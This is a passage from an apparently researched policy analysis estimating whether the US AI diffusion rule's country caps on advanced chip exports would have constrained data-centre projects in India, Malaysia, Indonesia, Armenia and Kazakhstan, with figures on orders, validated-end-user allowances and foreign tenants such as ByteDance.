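Deliveries to India would have reached the cap in 2026 under the high estimate and in early 2027 under the low one. The cap could have stopped purchases a few months earlier, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered the licences. AM Intelligence ordered in August 2026 for delivery early the next year, so BIS would probably have decided on its licence around the end of 2026. Under the low estimate, the cap would then have had room for about 3,600 of the order's 9,000 chips.

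Even under the low estimate, a doubled cap of 1,580 million TPP might not have been enough. It would have left 4% to spare at the lower score for Rubin, but at the higher score the total rises to 2,055 million TPP. Under the high estimate, the doubled cap would have lasted until the end of 2026 and run out with the first large orders for 2027.

National validated end user (NVEU) status would have solved AM Intelligence's problem, because its order is at most 36% of one NVEU's allowance for 2027. Yotta's chips total between 10 and 13 billion TPP, but one NVEU could have had only 5 billion. That would have covered all of Yotta's other chips and 10,000 to 15,000 of its 50,000 Rubins. Another approved company would have had to own and run the remaining Rubins.

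Approval was not guaranteed. Harithas notes that four US departments had to review each application, and the Indian government might have had to give assurances first. But Yotta and AM Intelligence would have known about the rule for more than a year before they ordered, probably long enough to apply.

The cap would have limited India if these companies had not obtained NVEU status, or if Yotta had bought everything it ordered. Yotta had still not completed that purchase in August 2026.

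### Who would have used the chips

Much of the private demand comes from abroad. An American customer has bought AM Intelligence's first capacity, and the infrastructure group's 10,000 B300s are also for an American company. Greenko's founder, Mahesh Kolli, said customers were "hunting desperately" for capacity.

Indian demand is weaker. A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government now plans to let IndiaAI's suppliers sell computing time worldwide at commercial prices. It will also buy five years of use from the winners of the latest round, after bidders complained about rising costs and short contracts.

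Use of the programme also appears modest, based on its own figures. By August 2026 the government had approved 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, about what 1,060 chips provide in a year. That total seems to leave out the biggest users. Sarvam, a start-up building a national language model, was due to get 6,688 of Yotta's H100s, which could provide 9.3 million GPU-hours in two months.

In 2026 and 2027 the cap would therefore have limited India's business of renting computing power to foreigners more than Indians' own access to AI. India would still have lost revenue, which could have paid for chips that Indian users would need later.

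### What analysts expected in early 2025

In a February 2025 brief, the think tank MP-IDSA judged that most Tier 2 countries' current needs were below the thresholds, but that the rule presented "substantial challenges" for India. Its main example, the goal of a 10,000-GPU supercomputer, was a poor one, because 10,000 H100s would have used only 20% of the cap, or 40% under the think tank's stricter way of counting TPP. Its advice has proved sounder. It identified NVEU status as Tier 2 countries' main route to advanced chips and said they would need more private-sector involvement to use it.

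Harithas, writing the same month, ranked India second after Malaysia among the countries the rule would hurt most. He based this on planned data-centre capacity, which includes sites for American hyperscalers, whose chips would not have counted towards the cap. He also cited Jamnagar, which he thought the restrictions could derail. He could not yet point to a firm order, but he was right that India's private plans would outgrow the limits. A year and a half later, Yotta and AM Intelligence placed large orders that would have tested the cap.

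Patel and colleagues expected the rule to have only a slight effect on national computing programmes, in which local companies rent out chips at subsidised prices. IndiaAI is one such programme, and its numbers support this prediction.

India's government showed little sign of concern about the American limits in its announcements about the programme. On 30 January 2025, two weeks after the rule's publication, MeitY announced that it had found over 18,000 GPUs, against a target of 10,000. It did not mention the limits in that release or in its March reply to parliament. But officials may have raised the issue privately with Washington, and a ministry promoting its own programme had little reason to mention a foreign obstacle.

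## Malaysia and Indonesia: capacity built for foreign tenants

Malaysia is the clearest case of a developing country that would have exceeded its cap. In 2026 a cloud company planned to build a single cluster there, equal to 1.8 times the cap, for ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. But foreign companies rent much of Malaysia's new capacity, so it is less clear that the cap would have deprived Malaysians of computing power. Indonesia attracts the same kind of business on a smaller scale, and its known chip orders would have fitted under the cap.

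Both countries were in Tier 2, and the World Bank classed both as upper-middle-income when the diffusion rule came out.

### What analysts expected Malaysia to build

Most of the construction is in Johor, the southern state that faces Singapore. Singapore stopped approving new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they strained its land, water and electricity supplies. Johor gained $35 billion of investment as a result, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026). The investors included Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba.

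In early 2025 Harithas forecast that Malaysia's data-centre capacity would grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, more than any country except the United States and China. Nearly half of the 2027 capacity would suit the densest AI servers, which draw up to 130 kilowatts per rack. Patel and colleagues, who track individual sites, counted about 3 gigawatts under construction. They said this was as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that only AI could explain so much capacity in one place.

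The chips allowed under the country cap would have filled very little of Malaysia's AI halls. The cap comes to about 29 megawatts of GB300s or 70 megawatts of H100s. If "nearly half" of 3.5 gigawatts means 1.7 gigawatts, the halls had room for about 59 times the cap in GB300s, or 24 times in H100s.

These multiples overstate the problem, because chips owned by validated companies did not count towards the cap. How much of the capacity would have stood empty depends on who was going to own the chips.

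### Who would have owned the chips

Three companies can share one Malaysian data centre. A developer such as DayOne, formerly GDS, leases out a building with power and cooling. A cloud company installs its own chips there, and a third company rents computing time on them. The rule's limits depended mainly on the cloud company, so knowing who the developer is helps little in working out which limit applied.

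The table shows the main plans that analysts discussed in 2025, plus the 2026 cluster. Except for that cluster, the multiples assume that the whole site or budget went to GB300 clusters at 2025 prices, so they are upper limits for those chips.

| Owner of the chips | Plan in Malaysia | Multiple of country cap | Route under the diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 628 megawatts of leases by 2027 | up to 22 | Licence, with a presumption of denial |
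| Aolani, renting to ByteDance | 36,000 GB200s | 1.8 | Country cap, or NVEU status |
| YTL, with Nvidia | $4.3 billion | up to 4.2 | Country cap, or NVEU status |
| Oracle | $6.5 billion | up to 6.4 | UVEU status within the 7% limit, or NVEU status |

#### ByteDance

Harithas expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027. DayOne was adding 415 megawatts by 2026, much of it for ByteDance.

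ByteDance's main obstacle to owning advanced Nvidia chips there would have been the existing US licence requirement for Chinese companies, rather than the cap. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have reviewed any application with a presumption of denial. But ByteDance could rent chips that another company owned, and the cap would have limited how many chips the smaller companies renting to it could buy.

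ByteDance could also have rented from an approved American cloud company, as long as it did not train the most advanced closed models. Patel and colleagues thought US officials intended this, so that Chinese companies would depend on American clouds and the US government could cut off their access. The rule would therefore have changed whom ByteDance rented from in Malaysia, but it might not have greatly reduced how much it rented.

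#### Oracle and the 7% limit

Oracle, an American software and cloud company, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. It could have become a universal validated end user (UVEU), which would have made it subject to the 7% limit for a single country. Harithas thought the plan would probably exceed that limit, and Patel and colleagues judged Oracle to be "way over" it.

At 2025 prices, $6.5 billion would buy clusters with about 84,500 GB300s, equivalent to 320,000 H100s. To keep that many in Malaysia, Oracle would have needed about 4.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide. The actual number would have been lower, since some of the money was presumably for buildings and ordinary servers.

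Oracle campaigned publicly against the rule. *Silent Saboteurs* (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen, 2025) quotes Oracle's executive vice-president, Ken Glueck, as saying "we need government to get out of the way". It also reports the reply from the rule's supporters that the percentages would have little immediate effect because they matched where AI chips already were. That was true of the industry as a whole, but Oracle had committed more to one Tier 2 country than its rivals had.

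Oracle had two ways around the problem. It could have expanded faster in Tier 1 countries, which Harithas thought would take a lot of new investment. Oracle has since made much of that investment by building very large data centres for OpenAI in the United States, and every chip there would have raised its Malaysian allowance. It could also have applied to be a national validated end user (NVEU) for Malaysia. The 2027 NVEU allowance of about 320,000 H100-equivalents matches what the entire $6.5 billion would buy. It is unclear whether BIS would have let a company combine the two statuses.

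#### YTL

YTL, a Malaysian conglomerate, has a $4.3 billion partnership with Nvidia to build supercomputers and sell AI cloud services. If YTL had spent the whole sum on GB300 clusters, it would have got about 56,000 chips, more than four times the country cap but only two-thirds of one NVEU's allowance for 2027.

YTL's prospects would therefore have depended on its application. The condition on Chinese network equipment could have been an obstacle, since Harithas notes that many Tier 2 companies had installed such equipment because it was cheap. If BIS had also wanted assurances from Malaysia's government, the government would have had to weigh them against its trade with China.

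#### The American hyperscalers

Harithas expected developers with empty halls to lease them to companies that already had UVEU status. The developers had borrowed to construct these expensive buildings and would owe loan payments even if the racks stayed empty. Filling them with older chips would have wasted the special cooling and power equipment.

But the hyperscalers had limits too. Microsoft's planned investments would have taken it "right up against the line" in Malaysia, according to Patel and colleagues, so it could not have taken over much of the space that others left. To fill 1.7 gigawatts with GB300s, approved companies would together have needed about 42 million H100-equivalents worldwide. By comparison, Amazon plans to install 2 million Nvidia GPUs in 2027 and 2028, which would equal 7.6 million H100s if they were all GB300s. The hyperscalers could have filled a good part of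 Malaysia's AI halls by the end of 2027, but probably not all of them.

Some American demand also reaches Malaysia through smaller companies. *OpenAI taps Firmus for Malaysia data center capacity* (Wang, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed a multi-year deal for dedicated capacity at two Malaysian sites belonging to Firmus, an Australian developer. Firmus comes from a Tier 1 country and could have applied for UVEU status. But a young company with two large sites in Malaysia might easily have had more than 7% of its chips there, in which case it would have needed NVEU status despite being an Australian company serving an American customer.

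### The cluster for ByteDance

Removing the cap let smaller cloud companies buy as many chips as they could finance. The best-documented example is Aolani, a cloud provider founded in Singapore. Tom's Hardware reports that Aolani had been leasing H100s to ByteDance since February 2025.

In March 2026 Reuters summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the two companies planned to install about 500 Nvidia systems containing roughly 36,000 chips in Malaysia, for more than $2.5 billion. ByteDance wanted the chips for research outside China and for its customers around the world. Tom's Hardware identifies the systems as racks of 72 GB200s, which Aolani would own and operate. Aolani had only about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, and it was unclear who would pay for the rest.

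The arrangement was legal. Aolani said its customers did not own the chips, and Nvidia said the export rules are designed to allow such clouds, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

Malaysia's cap under the diffusion rule would have been about 20,000 GB200s, and the cluster's 36,000 would have been 1.8 times that. Assurances from Malaysia's government could have doubled the cap, and the cluster would then have used 90% of it.

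The limit for an NVEU would have been high enough for the cluster, which equals about 90,000 H100s, because an NVEU could have had 120,000 in one country by early 2026. But an NVEU had to give BIS a list of its customers, and a company whose largest customer was Chinese would probably have struggled to get through a process meant to keep chips from serving China.

In September 2026, Aolani (2026) said it would install another 22,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips (the B300 family) in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027. These chips alone total more than 1.2 billion TPP, over one and a half times one country's cap, though they would have been divided between two countries' caps.

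The new chips would bring Aolani's total to over 48,000. This implies an earlier total of about 26,000, which is less than the 36,000 reported for ByteDance alone. Aolani may have scaled down the ByteDance cluster or left some of those chips out of its count.

Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reports that a month later Aolani signed letters of intent for another 500 megawatts in Malaysia, starting in the second half of 2027. It had committed to about 80 megawatts there in 2026. If filled with GB300s, the additional sites would hold 17 times Malaysia's cap. Even as an NVEU, Aolani could have run only about 186 megawatts of GB300s in the country. Letters of intent are not firm orders, though, and the new US licence requirements of November 2026 may change these plans.

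### What the trade figures show

Taiwan assembles a large share of the world's AI servers, so its exports give an idea of how many chips reached Malaysia. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). The figures come from Taiwanese government data compiled by a user of the social network X.

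Four months of imports were worth about five country caps at the early 2025 price of H100s, or 4.6 at the reported price of Aolani's cluster.

Some of the imported chips did not stay in Malaysia. Fortune (2025) reports that NationGate, a Malaysian company, is the only one in Southeast Asia that assembles Nvidia's GPUs into AI servers, and that its sales rose 720% in 2024 to 5.3 billion ringgit. Many of those servers may have gone to other countries. US officials also suspected that traders were sending chips to China through Malaysia and Singapore, and TrendForce links the record imports to that suspicion. Hyperscalers will have bought some of the remaining chips. Still, if only a fifth to a quarter of the imports were for Malaysian sites of companies without validated status, that share would have filled the cap by the end of April 2025.

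The timing probably inflated the figures. April was the last full month before the compliance date, and a buyer who expected BIS to refuse a licence had good reason to get chips into the country first.

Official Malaysian statistics are less specific but consistent with this. Imports of capital goods reached 22.7 billion ringgit in May 2025, 63.7% more than a year earlier, according to DOSM's *Malaysia External Trade Statistics* (2025). That category covers all kinds of machinery, so the figure doesn't show how many of the goods were AI servers.

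*Malaysia Import Data 2025* (ysabelle, 2026), from TradeInt, a company that sells trade data, puts Malaysia's full-year imports of computers at $17.6 billion and of office machine and computer parts at $6.5 billion. About $7.9 billion of the combined total came from Taiwan. If that figure is comparable with the Taiwanese data, more than 80% of the year's deliveries from Taiwan had arrived by April, which would fit a rush to beat the deadline. The two sources' figures may not be comparable, since customs offices can record the same chip under different headings.

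A ByteDance subsidiary appears in the same data with imports of $5.1 billion, twice the price of the Aolani cluster. TradeInt's ranking of companies is out of order, so the number may be unreliable. If it is right, the imports should be mostly ordinary servers, network equipment and weaker chips, because ByteDance needed a licence to import advanced ones. ByteDance's 628 megawatts of leased capacity would in any case have held other equipment besides restricted chips.

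### Capacity in use and Malaysia's own limits

Construction has been slower than early forecasts suggested. In July 2026, the property consultancy JLL put Johor's planned capacity at 7,000 megawatts, eight times the current level, AsiaOne reports, which implies that about 875 megawatts were in operation. Other regions add to the national total, but reaching 3,500 megawatts by 2027 now looks ambitious.

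Estimates of future capacity vary widely. *Kapasiti pusat data Malaysia dijangka melonjak* (Zulkifli, 2026) reports that Malaysia's operating capacity should almost quadruple. *Southeast Asia data centre investment to hit $35bn by 2031* (Stan, 2026) cites the research firm Arizton, which counts a pipeline of 6 gigawatts for all of Southeast Asia, with Malaysia in the lead. JLL counts more than that for Johor alone, so JLL's total must include many early-stage projects.

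Lenders remain willing to finance data centers in Johor. In October 2026, DayOne raised another 15 billion ringgit ($3.67 billion) from seven banks, doubling its financing there (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*).

Malaysian states have begun to set their own limits on data centres. Johor has vetted projects more strictly since 2024, and in late 2025 it banned two types of data centre that need as much as 50 million litres of water a day. Developers there must show where their electricity will come from, and approval increasingly depends on renewable power. Selangor has no outright ban but requires 30% local content in areas such as cooling systems. In February 2026 residents of southern Johor held the country's first protests against a data-centre complex.

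Electricity may become the tightest of these limits. The energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecasts that data centres could account for about 40% of Johor's electricity demand by 2035 (cited in Hsiao, 2026, *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*). Malaysia's central bank estimates that one 50-megawatt centre uses as much electricity as 22,000 households.

Malaysia would still have reached its cap before it ran into these constraints. A tenth of Johor's 875 megawatts could power three times the cap in GB300s, or 1.25 times the cap in H100s. Buyers in South Africa and Kenya ran short of power, money or customers long before they neared their caps. Malaysia had enough of all three to pass its cap within the period the rule covered, unless validated companies had owned nearly all the chips.

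### Indonesia

Indonesia has spare land and electricity. Goujon and colleagues rank it among the ten countries that had added the most surplus generating capacity over the previous five years. Its best-known AI site is a campus at Jatiluhur, in West Java, where the developer BDx has finished the first phase. BDx designed the campus to run on renewable power, with up to 120 kilowatts per rack, and could expand it to 500 megawatts. If tenants filled all 500 megawatts with GB300s, they would install about 17 times the country's cap. Harithas counted Indonesia among the countries the rule would hurt.

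The chip orders reported so far are much smaller. Indosat, one of Indonesia's largest telephone companies, announced a $200 million AI centre with Nvidia in 2024. If all the money had been spent on H100s at early 2025 prices, it would have bought 8,000, or 16% of the cap. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Indosat had bought 32 racks of GB200s, about 2,300 chips, for roughly $100 million, and that they were to be used by INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai.

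ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s at an Indonesian data centre, according to Tom's Hardware.

| Order or plan | Million TPP | Multiple of one buyer's yearly exemption | Share of Indonesia's cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indosat, 2,300 GB200s | 91 | 3.4 | 12% |
| Cluster for ByteDance, 7,000 B200s | 252 | 9.4 | 32% |

Both would have needed licences, and together they would have used well under half of the cap. BIS would then have presumed approval, although officials might have examined the applications more closely because of the Chinese customers.

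Tencent has pledged $500 million for its third Indonesian data centre by 2030. Because it is a Chinese company, it faced the same limits as ByteDance on owning restricted chips, with or without the diffusion rule. It can still fill a data centre with ordinary servers or Chinese chips.

Alibaba seems to be moving that way in Malaysia, where it opened its sixth data centre in November 2026. ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026) describes the company as betting on replacements for foreign AI chips. In early 2025 Harithas thought Chinese chipmakers could not yet supply export markets, because they made too few chips and those chips were one or two generations behind Nvidia's. If that is changing, developers in both countries would have had another way to fill their data centres under a cap.

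### Whose demand counts

The cap would have been binding in Malaysia because BIS would have refused to license a large part of Aolani's cluster unless Aolani had obtained NVEU status or Malaysia had given assurances. People disagree about whether this would have held Malaysia back.

On one view, the caps would not have limited developing countries such as Malaysia, because the demand for chips there was Chinese. US officials wanted to stop Chinese companies from getting around the export controls by using chips abroad. In March 2025 Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to build AI models in its data centres. The Malaysian government responded by checking whether the reports were true (Fortune, *Malaysia is verifying media reports*, 2025). If BIS had prevented such projects, no Malaysian hospital or start-up would have lost computing time it was using.

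The demand can also move easily. ByteDance can move from Johor to Norway, so it evidently has little need of Malaysia in particular. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that the company gained access to more than 2,000 B200s in Norway through Nscale, a British cloud company. A ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Norway and the United Kingdom were both in Tier 1, so Nscale could have bought unlimited chips for that site under the diffusion rule. Harithas expected Australia to pick up much of the business that Malaysia lost.

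The same fact also supports the opposite view, because if ByteDance could go elsewhere, Malaysia would have borne most of the loss in rents, construction work and taxes. Harithas also objects to the idea that Tier 2 countries needed few chips because they were never serious contenders in AI. He argues that barring a country from competing is very different from telling it that it is unlikely to win.

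There is little evidence of local benefit. The American company Vertiv opened a factory in Johor that makes power and cooling equipment for data centres. It expects to create up to 500 skilled jobs by 2027, according to SoyaCincau's *Vertiv opens Johor AI infrastructure factory in Senai* (2026). The factory serves all of Asia, so only some of those jobs depend on Malaysian data centres. NationGate's server business is larger, but the diffusion rule had an exception for manufacturing, so the company could probably have kept assembling servers for export.

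Ng Sze Han, the Selangor state official responsible for investment, told Reuters that data centres need a lot of capital but "historically they have delivered limited spillover to the local economy". Selangor introduced its local-content requirement to change that. His remark is more credible because an official who wants to attract investment has little reason to play down its benefits.

Local cloud services are the most important benefit for this question because they would give Malaysians direct use of the chips. Aolani says its deal with Nvidia will widen access for local companies, including small ones, and Xinhua reports that the company's new sites will serve local as well as global customers. Neither announcement gives a figure for the local share. Foreign contracts could plausibly lead to local services, since a large contract can help a cloud company borrow enough to build, and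 the company can then sell spare capacity nearby. But ByteDance was going to use about 36,000 chips, and nobody has reported a Malaysian customer anywhere near that size.

Foreign tenants could also have harmed local users under the diffusion rule by using up the cap first. If Aolani had received the first licences, for 20,000 of its GB200s, none of the cap would have been left for a Malaysian bank that wanted 5,000 H100s. The bank could have bought 1,700 a year under the low-volume exemption, or rented from an American cloud company in Johor. A local cloud provider that wanted to compete with the Americans would have had to get NVEU status or wait until 2028.

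## Armenia and Kazakhstan: easier small orders, one very large project

Before the diffusion rule, buyers in Armenia and Kazakhstan needed a US licence to import AI chips, unlike buyers in Malaysia, India or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had imposed this requirement in late 2023. The diffusion rule made importing easier for small buyers in Armenia and Kazakhstan, and a Kazakh minister says his government used the rule to buy a national supercomputer. In Armenia, an American company has since obtained licences for chips totalling about 3.4 times the country cap.

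### The countries that already needed licences

BIS sorts countries into groups according to the risks it sees in exporting to them. In October 2023 it extended its chip controls to groups D:1 (national security concerns) and D:4 (missile technology) as well as to the arms-embargoed group D:5. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* lists the members. Sixteen developing countries were in D:1 or D:4 without being under an arms embargo when the diffusion rule came out, and so were in Tier 2:

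- Armenia, Azerbaijan, Georgia and Moldova
- Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan, Turkmenistan, Uzbekistan and Mongolia
- Egypt, Jordan and Yemen
- Pakistan, Laos and Vietnam

A university in Tashkent that wanted eight H100s in 2024 needed a US licence. Under the diffusion rule's low-volume exemption, it could have bought up to about 1,700 a year by signing a statement. Buyers who wanted more needed a licence with or without the rule, but the rule also limited how much BIS would license for the whole country.

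The regulations are contradictory on whether exporters could use the low-volume exception for these sixteen countries. A general section, eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, lists the exceptions that exporters may use when sending advanced chips to D:1 and D:4 countries. When BIS rewrote that list in the diffusion rule, it added two of the rule's new exceptions but not the low-volume one. Read literally, the list therefore prevented exporters from using the low-volume exception in the countries where it would have replaced an existing licence requirement.

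BIS probably did not intend this. The exemption's own section, BIS's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025), excludes only Macau, the embargoed countries and companies based in them. The US Census Bureau set up its export filing system to accept the exemption for every other country, according to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*. But the contradiction was still in the regulations in July 2026, and a cautious exporter might have applied for a licence anyway.

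### Kazakhstan's supercomputer

Kazakhstan provides the best evidence that the exemption worked. Its national supercomputer, Alem.Cloud, has 496 Nvidia H200s, according to *National Supercomputer*, a page from National Information Technologies, the state company that runs the supercomputer. The machine had reached the country by 20 May 2025, when the Government of Kazakhstan published *The Most Powerful Supercomputer in Central Asia Arrives in Kazakhstan*. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev launched the machine that July.

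Kazakhstan's digital minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, said the "quota system" that the United States introduced in January 2025 had let the country import the chips without a special export licence. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan's New Supercomputer Marks Breakthrough in National Tech Independence* reports that the government hurried to design the supercomputer and complete delivery because it expected stricter rules in May.

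Madiyev's account fits the rule. The exemption was available from January, and 496 H200s come to 7.9 million TPP, less than a third of one buyer's yearly limit. There was less need to hurry than he suggested, because the exemption would have continued after 15 May, when exporters were due to start complying with the rest of the rule. Hurrying may still have been sensible, because a new administration was reviewing the whole scheme. Although BIS never enforced the country caps, the diffusion rule seems to have sped up at least one purchase in a developing country.

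The chips alone would have cost about $12 million at the early 2025 price of an H100. The complete system would have cost about $30 million at the $60,000 per GPU that Cassava budgeted in Africa.

Two other systems in the region were also small. Kazakhtelecom, Kazakhstan's main telephone company, bought its own H200 machine for a data centre in Almaty. Orda's *NVIDIA H200 Supercomputer Arrives in Kazakhstan, Launch Expected in 10 Days* gives its size as 6.7 million "CUDA cores", the small arithmetic units inside Nvidia's chips. Each H200 has 16,896, so the machine has about 400 chips.

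Uzbekistan's digital ministry installed a B200 machine in 2026. TOP500's *Ministry of Digital Technologies of the Republic of Uzbekistan* lists 20,736 cores. A server with two 56-core processors and eight B200s, each with 148 processing units, counts as 1,296 cores, so the total equals exactly 16 servers, or 128 B200s.

| System | Chips | Million TPP | Share of one buyer's yearly exemption | Share of country cap |
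|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alem.Cloud, Kazakhstan | 496 H200s | 7.9 | 29% | 1.0% |
| Kazakhtelecom | about 400 H200s | 6.3 | 24% | 0.8% |
| Digital ministry, Uzbekistan | 128 B200s | 4.6 | 17% | 0.6% |

Even if BIS had treated Kazakhstan's government and Kazakhtelecom as one buyer, their machines would have used only about half of one year's exemption.

Madiyev expects Kazakhstan to eventually need at least 10 exaflops, five times the government's figure of 2 exaflops for Alem.Cloud. The Alem.Cloud figure counts 8-bit operations on sparse data. Measured the same way, 10 exaflops is about 2,500 H200s, or 40 million TPP. The government could have imported that many chips without a licence over two calendar years, and they would equal only 5% of the country cap.

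The supercomputer also serves mainly local users. Start-ups, universities and government agencies can use it for free under a national programme, while most foreign customers pay commercial rates. Madiyev said many Kazakh companies and researchers had previously rented computing from Amazon and Google, often at high cost.

BIS removed the exemption with the rest of the scheme in November 2026. The earlier decision not to enforce the diffusion rule covered only its new requirements, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, so older licence requirements stayed in force. A ministry in Tashkent that wants another 16 servers presumably has to apply for a licence again, so the end of the diffusion rule tightened controls on small public buyers in these sixteen countries.

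### Firebird's data centre in Armenia

Firebird is a San Francisco company that builds AI data centres and rents out their computing power. Nvidia announced Firebird's Armenian project in June 2025. That November, Firebird received its first US export authorisation and committed an initial $500 million, according to a company release (Firebird, 2025). Commersant reported that the facility would draw 100 megawatts and that Firebird's chief executive, Razmig Hovaghimian, expected the first phase to be running by the second quarter of 2026.

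The second approval came in February 2026, when US Vice President JD Vance visited Yerevan. It allowed the sale of another 41,000 GB300s and raised the project's budget to $4 billion, according to Armenpress' *Firebird and U.S. Government Announce Phase 2 of Armenia AI Megaproject*. Firebird said the new total was 50,000 GPUs.

The first site opened in August 2026 at Hrazdan, about 45 kilometres from Yerevan. It has 6,144 B200s and a 15-megawatt power supply, according to The Next Web's *Armenia just opened the region's biggest AI factory*. Adding the 41,000 GB300s gives 47,144 chips, which Firebird evidently rounded up to 50,000.

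How far Firebird's project exceeds Armenia's cap depends on the mix of chips. Fifty thousand GB300s would total 3 billion TPP, or 3.8 times the cap. The chips Firebird installed or had approval to buy total about 2.7 billion TPP, or 3.4 times the cap and 1.7 times the doubled cap.

The published money and power figures are consistent with that total. At the 2025 price of about $1 billion for 13,000 GB300s, $4 billion would buy some 52,000. The 41,000 GB300s would need about 90 megawatts, which with the first site's 15 comes to 105, close to the size that Firebird first announced. (Armenia would hardly have one of the five largest AI clusters in the world, as the Ministry of High-Tech Industry of Armenia's *Armenia as a Global AI Hub* (2026) predicted, since other companies already run clusters that draw several times as much power.)

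Outside investors are supplying some of the money. The cloud company CoreWeave invested in Firebird earlier in 2026, and Nvidia intends to invest too, according to Nvidia's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia*. Nvidia's investment would help finance a buyer of its own chips.

### What the diffusion rule would have required

The first site would have needed a licence under the diffusion rule, as it did in reality. Its B200s total 221 million TPP, which is eight times the yearly exemption for one buyer. But that is only 28% of Armenia's cap, so BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of approval.

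The 41,000 GB300s would have exceeded Armenia's cap. After the first site, the cap would have had room for about 9,500 of them, or about 22,700 if Armenia's government had given the assurances that doubled the cap. BIS counted chips when it licensed them, so Firebird's February 2026 application would have hit the limit six months before its first site opened.

Firebird could have avoided this by becoming a national validated end user (NVEU) for Armenia. An NVEU could have had about 4.3 billion TPP in one country by the end of 2026, and Firebird's approved chips come to 63% of that. Universal status would not have helped, even though Firebird is American, because it would have let the company put only 7% of its chips in Armenia.

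| Stage | Chips | Million TPP | Multiple of country cap | Share of one NVEU's allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened, August 2026 | 6,144 B200s | 221 | 0.3 | 6% (third quarter of 2026) |
| With the February 2026 approval | plus 41,000 GB300s | 2,681 | 3.4 | 63% (end of 2026) |
| Plan for end of 2027, if all further chips are GB300s | 70,000 in total | 4,053 | 5.1 | 80% (2027) |
| Plan for end of 2027, if all further chips are Rubins | 70,000 in total | 5,900 to 7,300 | 7.4 to 9.2 | 116% to 143% (2027) |

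Firebird, a San Francisco company importing chips into Armenia, fits two provisions of the rule. One gave companies from Tier 1 countries a presumption of approval with no stated limit on quantity, which might have offered Firebird another way around the cap. But the next paragraph of the rule, as AGORA reproduces it, applied the country cap to exports "to or within" any destination outside Tier 1.

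BIS never had to decide which reading was correct. Its explanation of the rule supports the more generous one, because it describes the cap as applying to companies based outside the favoured countries. But under that reading, an American company could have avoided the 7% limit on universal validated end users by applying for ordinary licences, which would have undermined one of the rule's main restrictions.

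Under the generous reading, licences for Firebird could have used up Armenia's cap without stopping Firebird itself, because BIS planned to count licences by destination, whoever the buyer was. A local company that wanted 2,000 GB300s would then have faced a policy of denial. NVEU status would have avoided this problem.

### The licences Firebird received

The older licensing system that applied in Armenia had no published limit on quantity, so US officials could approve 41,000 GB300s at once. That is about three times as many as the diffusion rule would have allowed the whole country over three years under ordinary licences.

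BIS would probably have given Firebird NVEU status if the rule had been in force. The status was open to companies building in group D:1 countries such as Armenia, and BIS seems unlikely to have refused it to an American company whose expansion the vice president was announcing in person. Firebird would have had to meet the published security standards and account for its chips regularly, and Armenia might have had to give assurances. The cap would have limited Firebird only if its application had failed or taken too long.

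Both systems left the decision to officials in Washington. The Next Web argues that the whole project depended on the US licence and that the United States is using computing power to gain influence in a region where it has had little. With a published cap, Armenia would have known how much it could expect without a special arrangement, but Firebird's project far exceeded that amount.

### Plans for 2027

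Firebird now wants more than 70,000 Blackwell and Rubin chips and 300 megawatts in Armenia by the end of 2027. The NVEU allowance could have limited a project of that size. Once the chips the US has already approved were counted, it would have left room for only 12,000 to 17,000 Rubins.

The plan's figures are hard to reconcile. The Next Web lists a second site with 75,000 Rubins and 125 megawatts, and a third of similar size, so the second alone would exceed the overall chip target. It would also have less than 1.7 kilowatts per chip, compared with 2.4 at Yotta's planned data centre in Delhi. Perhaps Firebird counts each Rubin as two, since the chip contains two large pieces of silicon. Either way, reaching 300 megawatts would require twenty times the first site's power within about 17 months.

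It is also uncertain whether Firebird will have enough customers. Its first named customer is Perplexity, an American AI search company, and The Next Web doubts that this is enough to justify 300 megawatts in the Caucasus. Firebird has reserved 20% of its capacity for local users and the rest for foreign companies, according to ServerNews' *Firebird готовится превратить Армению в американский ИИ-хаб* (2026), which cites Bloomberg.

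That local share is large for a country of about three million people. At the first site it comes to 44 million TPP, over five times the capacity of Kazakhstan's national supercomputer. If Firebird kept the same share after installing the 41,000 GB300s, local users would have 536 million TPP, or 68% of the country cap. Armenians may not use nearly that much, but even all of it would have fit under the cap, whereas the foreign customers' 80% would have exceeded it.

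Kazakhstan could follow the same path. Madiyev, now deputy prime minister, attended the opening at Hrazdan, and Firebird plans to build about 2 gigawatts of data centres, some of them in Kazakhstan. The country has signed agreements worth $10 billion on AI and digital infrastructure, according to its prime minister. They include a binding term sheet between Firebird and Kazakhtelecom for the Data Center Valley project.

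A term sheet outlines a deal and is not a chip order, and the $10 billion presumably covers buildings and power as well as chips. But a tenth of that money, spent on GB300 clusters at 2025 prices, would have filled Kazakhstan's cap. To exceed the cap, Firebird would have needed a separate NVEU authorisation for Kazakhstan.

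## Whether cost, power or finance would have come first

Three of the ten projects below would have exceeded the country cap, and all three depend on foreign customers.

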